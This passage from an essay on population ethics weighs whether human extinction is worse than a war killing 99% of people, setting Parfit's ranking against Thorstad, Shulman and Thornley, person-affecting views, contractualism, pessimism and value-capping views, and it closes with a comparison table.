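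Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who fear existential catastrophe worry about technology. The model also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, and Ord's own account of neglect suggests that they won't. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would do much to protect it from an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligent machine.

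Thorstad's doubts are reasonable, but he doesn't cover every reason for optimism. He sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He also doesn't discuss Bostrom's suggestion that a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover.

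To keep the expected future short, Thorstad would also have to show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely unlikely, but he claims only that the arguments for one are inconclusive. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20% per century for good. The expected future is still about 6.4 trillion lives, and the second difference is about 800 times the first, again assuming certain recovery.

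### The case without the distant future

Shulman and Thornley think governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Ord estimates that the next 100 years carry a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these estimates into a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

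Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that many measures against these catastrophes would pass the same test, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. Their 1% figure is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, although some researchers doubt that its effects on the climate would be severe enough to kill that many.

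Shulman and Thornley's argument relies on the deaths of people alive today, and so mainly on the first difference, between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity. This is an advantage in a democracy, since most members of the public surveyed thought the first difference was greater. Shulman and Thornley also object that Bostrom's kind of argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in existential risk. They expect policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce that risk by almost as much as policy based on the long-term future.

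The two approaches lead to different conclusions about measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. A refuge might save only a few thousand people, too few to justify much spending if only present lives count. But if everyone else died and those few thousand could rebuild, the refuge would prevent nearly all of the loss in Parfit's second difference. Shulman and Thornley think that governments should fund such refuges when their citizens are willing to pay for them, and that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade other citizens to support them.

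## How rival moral theories judge the same three outcomes

Shulman and Thornley set future generations aside for the sake of argument, but some moral philosophers would leave them out of Parfit's comparison because they think people who are never born lose nothing. On this view, most of what Parfit counts as the loss from extinction is a loss to nobody.

### Losses to nobody

Parfit calls the idea behind this objection the *narrow person-affecting principle*, which says that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. Extinction can still be worse than the 99% war under this principle, because it also kills the last 80 million people. But anyone who accepts the principle will naturally measure how bad an outcome is by what existing people lose. By deaths alone, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, and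 the harm the war does to its survivors makes the ratio even larger.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) tests the narrow person-affecting principle on a gentler form of extinction. Everyone chooses to live for a thousand years, even though this makes them sterile, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, so the principle implies that this outcome is no worse than humanity's survival. Parfit thinks it would probably be very much worse, though he admits that the principle isn't obviously mistaken.

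Parfit's main argument against the narrow principle is the *non-identity problem*. Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease that kills at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now is worse for nobody, since the first child's life is worth living and that child would otherwise never have existed. The same problem arises when a community chooses a cheap energy policy that warms the planet. The policy changes who has children and when, so the people later killed by floods and heatwaves would not have existed under the cleaner policy, and the narrow principle implies that the cheap policy makes nothing worse.

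A defender could adopt the weaker principle that an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Parfit replies by comparing three outcomes. In the first, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In the third, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. Moving from the first to the second is better for Kate, and moving from the second to the third is better for Ruth. Neither move is worse for anyone, yet the total years lived fall from 120 to 40.

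These are good reasons to reject the narrow principles, but they don't establish Parfit's ranking. Clare has one child either way, while extinction means there are no later people. Someone can consistently think that future people should have good lives if there are any, and that it doesn't matter whether there are any. On that view, the difference between peace and the 99% war may be larger than on the narrow principle, because the war could leave later generations with worse lives than the people who would have lived after peace.

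### Can existence be a benefit?

Parfit therefore needs to show that existence itself can be good for people. In *Reasons and Persons* he thought it defensible either to accept or to deny this, but by 2017 he accepted it. The usual objection is that a benefit must make someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and nobody is ever in a state of not existing. Parfit replies with the case of Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. The suffering would be bad for Sam, even though without it there would be no Sam to be better off. Parfit argues that if a life can be bad for someone in this way, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way.

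Parfit's *Wide Principle* counts an outcome as in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the alternative would have benefited different people. Extinction denies the benefit of existence to everyone who would have lived after humanity recovered from the war, so the difference between the war and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and the war.

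Parfit separates the question of which outcome is worse from the question of what we should do. He finds it fairly plausible that we should sometimes give a smaller benefit to existing people instead of a larger one to people who don't yet exist, even though this makes the outcome worse. So someone who feels a special duty to the living can still accept his ranking of the three outcomes.

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, attacks a broader family of views, on which we never have to create extra people. One attraction of these views is that they avoid the sacrifices the total view can demand. Suppose that humanity might last a billion years and include 10^17 wonderful lives. On the total view, everyone alive should accept a life barely worth living if this raises the chance of that future by about eight in a hundred million. (Thornley's own figure is ten times as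 high, an arithmetical slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

In another case, surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body. Without the operation, her life has a welfare of 80. If she splits, she has a welfare of 70 before the operation, and each of her two successors has 100 after it. If the successors are treated as extra people, splitting is worse for the only person who counts, since 70 is less than 80. But splitting seems better for Anna. She would do well if only one half survived, and it is hard to see how the survival of the other half could harm her.

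However, if humans reproduced by splitting every 70 years, the far future would consist of successors of people alive today. If those successors counted fully, the same enormous sacrifices would again be required for the same tiny chances.

Believers in person-affecting views could accept this result, because Anna has a connection to her successors that nobody has to an unrelated stranger born in a million years, and because real humans don't split. Thornley's argument therefore weakens one reason for preferring these views, but it doesn't prove that unborn strangers count. A simpler case that he takes from a referee may be more persuasive. If one person could secure a long and happy human future by enduring a scratched finger, the stricter person-affecting views would forbid doing so.

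### Roberts's neutrality

Melinda Roberts defends the opposite conclusion with a more careful principle. Her *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025) responds to a 2024 paper by Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan argues that people who might exist matter for their own sakes, and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

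Roberts accepts both claims but denies that they make extinction bad. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome in which the child lives, but the happiness a child would have had doesn't count against the outcome in which the child is never born. Other things equal, extinction makes things neither better nor worse on this view.

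McMahan's counterexample is a distant planet that we could populate with many happy people and far fewer miserable ones. If only the misery counts, populating the planet seems wrong. Roberts replies that it is permissible because each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life, just as parents may take a favorable gamble on their child's behalf. But she accepts that the outcome with the miserable settlers is worse than the one in which nobody settles the planet.

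That concession matters here because Parfit is comparing outcomes. Any long human future will include some miserable people, and on Roberts's view other people's happiness doesn't make up for their misery. In a long enough future, that misery could outweigh the deaths of the last 80 million people, making extinction better than the 99% war. Her neutrality holds only when other things are equal, and they are unlikely to be equal over a billion years.

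McMahan acknowledges that his view also has a problem. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if the reason to create them is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Parfit's distinction between better outcomes and duties helps only if there is a good explanation of why such a large improvement in the outcome creates so little duty.

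### Contractualism

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* is a theory of which actions are wrong, so it doesn't directly rank outcomes. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only on their own behalf, so nobody can object simply because the world would contain less happiness.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), concludes that we can wrong only people who did, do or will exist. A principle that allows us not to create someone places no burden on that person. In her view, causing extinction can be wrong for reasons such as killing people early, but not because it prevents future lives.

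This removes Parfit's reason for thinking the second difference greater, but it doesn't automatically make the first difference greater. Each person killed has much the same complaint in either war, and contractualists find it hard to add up different people's complaints. They would condemn both wars, but they need some way to take numbers into account before they can say that killing 7.92 billion people is worse than killing 80 million.

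Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Someone who would be glad to be alive could therefore object to a principle that leaves them unborn. Beard and Kaczmarek build on Parfit's 2017 view rather than the one in *On What Matters* (2011), where he thought that people who never exist could not have such reasons to object and appealed to the impartial reasons of people who do exist.

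Finneron-Burns worries that if possible people can object, almost any action will wrong somebody who could have existed. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims of possible people may weigh less than those of existing people. They also concede that their argument doesn't force a contractualist to change position. Even if it did, Parfit's ranking would not follow, because it depends on how *many* future people there could be. A contractualist who considers complaints one at a time can't add up billions of small ones to make a huge objection to extinction.

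### If the future would be bad

Pessimists agree with Parfit that the future matters, but expect it to contain more bad than good. If they are right, the longer humanity would otherwise survive, the better extinction looks, and recovery from the 99% war would be a misfortune.

In *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, Häyry describes two arguments that having children is wrong. The shorter one is David Benatar's claim that even the best lives are very bad. Häyry's own argument allows that most lives are good. He thinks every family line will eventually produce someone whose life isn't worth living. If it is wrong to sacrifice that person for the benefit of everyone else in the line, it is always wrong to have children.

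The ban on sacrifice is hard to accept in this form because it would also seem to count against saving a child's life. The child may go on to have descendants, and one of them may be miserable.

Parfit considers the bleak view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thinks our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. At the end of the second volume of *On What Matters*, he suggests that it may depend on us and our successors whether it will all have been worth it. This hope can be reasonable even if the future does not justify what past people suffered. But our successors may not prevent the suffering they could prevent, and Parfit's ranking requires the expected future to be good. Toby Handfield doubts that it always will be. He argues that impartial reasons to prolong the species are liable to reverse with time, and will eventually favour hastening its end.

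### Does the ranking need the total view?

The total view gives Parfit's ranking most directly, but he rejects it because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. Owen Clifton raises a related problem in an abstract published by Queen's University. A dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so the utilitarian view can't explain why losing the utopia would be terrible but losing the dystopia would not.

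In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a view that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still make extinction a huge loss. On this view, the quality of people's lives always matters, but the value of having more happiness is capped within each period. He illustrates the cap with a series in which the first life adds 1 unit of value, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, so the total never passes 2 however many lives there are.

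Because the cap applies separately to each period, a new century can add as much value as the last one did. If ten billion people are enough to reach the cap, extinction loses the full value of the ten million centuries in a billion years, while the 99% war loses only part of the value of the centuries before recovery. The difference between the war and extinction is still enormous. But crowding trillions of people into one century would add almost nothing, so Bostrom's largest population estimates would count for much less.

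Parfit compares ten people who each suffer agony for fifty years with ten million who each suffer it for fifty years minus a day. He finds it very implausible that the extra millions make almost no difference, so he sets no limit on the total badness of suffering. He then imagines an enormous population in which nearly everyone has an excellent life, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living.

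If each group of ten billion people lives in a different century, the good in each century outweighs the suffering of one person, and the whole future is very good. If they all live in the same century, on many Earth-like planets, the good reaches its cap while the suffering keeps adding up, and the outcome is very bad. The same lives make the outcome very good or very bad depending on when people live them. Parfit calls this the *Absurd Conclusion*, and gives up the cap because of it.

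Parfit considers two replacements. On the first, extra lives add value without limit, but only if their quality is above what he calls the Valueless Level. On the second, every life worth living adds some value, but no number of mediocre lives could be worth as much as one blissful life. He finds that both still have implausible implications, though less serious ones. On the first view, extinction would still be a huge loss if the survivors' descendants had good enough lives. But if their lives stayed just below the Valueless Level, they would add nothing to offset the suffering of an unlucky few. A long enough future of that kind would be worse than none, so recovery would have to restore the quality of life as well as the population.

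In 2017, Parfit proposed counting both the total benefit to everyone and the benefit to each person. He compared a million people with a welfare of 1,000 each and a hundred billion people with a welfare of 1 each. The larger population has a hundred times the total welfare, but each person has a thousandth as much. He judged the smaller population better. He admitted that other arguments might still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

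Even the average view, which ranks outcomes by the average quality of all the lives ever lived, can support Parfit's ranking. If future lives would be much better than past ones, a long future would raise the average, and extinction would prevent this. The 99% war would hardly affect the average if humanity fully recovered. Parfit has good reasons to reject this view, since it makes the value of having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. But someone who holds it can agree with his ranking without thinking that more lives are better.

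### Valuing humanity itself

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference from extinction is that other people will live on after them. Some philosophers think this matters for reasons other than the number of happy lives to come.

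Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. Someone can value a species of tiger in this way and want it to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. Humanity survives the 99% war but not extinction, so extinction is bad in a way that the war is not. This loss need not be greater if extinction prevents a trillion future lives rather than a billion.

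Valuing humanity's survival for its own sake doesn't settle whether the second difference, between the war and extinction, is greater than the first, between peace and the war. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference involves 7.84 billion more deaths than the second, so humanity's survival would have to matter more than those additional deaths. Some people will find that obvious and others monstrous. An advantage of this view is that it depends less on whether humanity would recover from the war, since humanity would survive even if it never rebuilt its cities.

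In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler connects humanity's survival to what living people value. He asks how people would react if they learned that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their own deaths. He expects that many would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Survivors of the 99% war could continue some of the projects of the dead, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

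If events after death can affect people's interests, even someone who cares only about people who have existed could count extinction as a further loss to the dead, because nobody would continue their work. But most people would probably lose more by dying than by having nobody continue their work, so this alone may not make the difference between the war and extinction greater than the difference between peace and the war. A few generations of successors might also be enough to continue most projects, so the loss need not grow with every extra million years humanity could have survived.

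Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. If so, extinction in a nuclear war is bad because of what it does to the people who die, not because it comes early. Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons to delay extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There will be a last generation whenever humanity ends, so these reasons don't obviously make a later end better from an impartial point of view.

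One could reply that it matters whether someone dies at 20 or 80, even though everyone dies eventually. The comparison is imperfect because a person who dies at 20 misses years they would have enjoyed, while humanity as a whole doesn't enjoy anything. Parfit could make a better reply by appealing to the ideal goods. If science is unfinished and the world is still unjust, an early extinction would prevent achievements that a later one might not.

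The table assumes that 8 billion people are alive and that recovery from the 99% war is likely.

| View | Greater difference | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting principle | First | People who are never born lose nothing |
| Parfit's Wide Principle | Second | A good life benefits the person who lives it |
| Roberts's neutrality | First | Missing happiness doesn't count against extinction |
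| Scanlon's contractualism | First, if numbers count | Only people who did, do or will exist can object |
| Pessimism | First | Extinction may be better than the 99% war |
| Total view | Second | Future lives must be happy on balance |
| Capped value in each period | Second | Each new century adds value |
| Average view | Second, if future lives are much better than past ones | Extinction prevents the average from rising |
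| Frick's final value of humanity | Depends on its weight | Survival must matter more than 7.84 billion deaths |
| Lenman's view of timing | First | An early extinction is no worse for being early |
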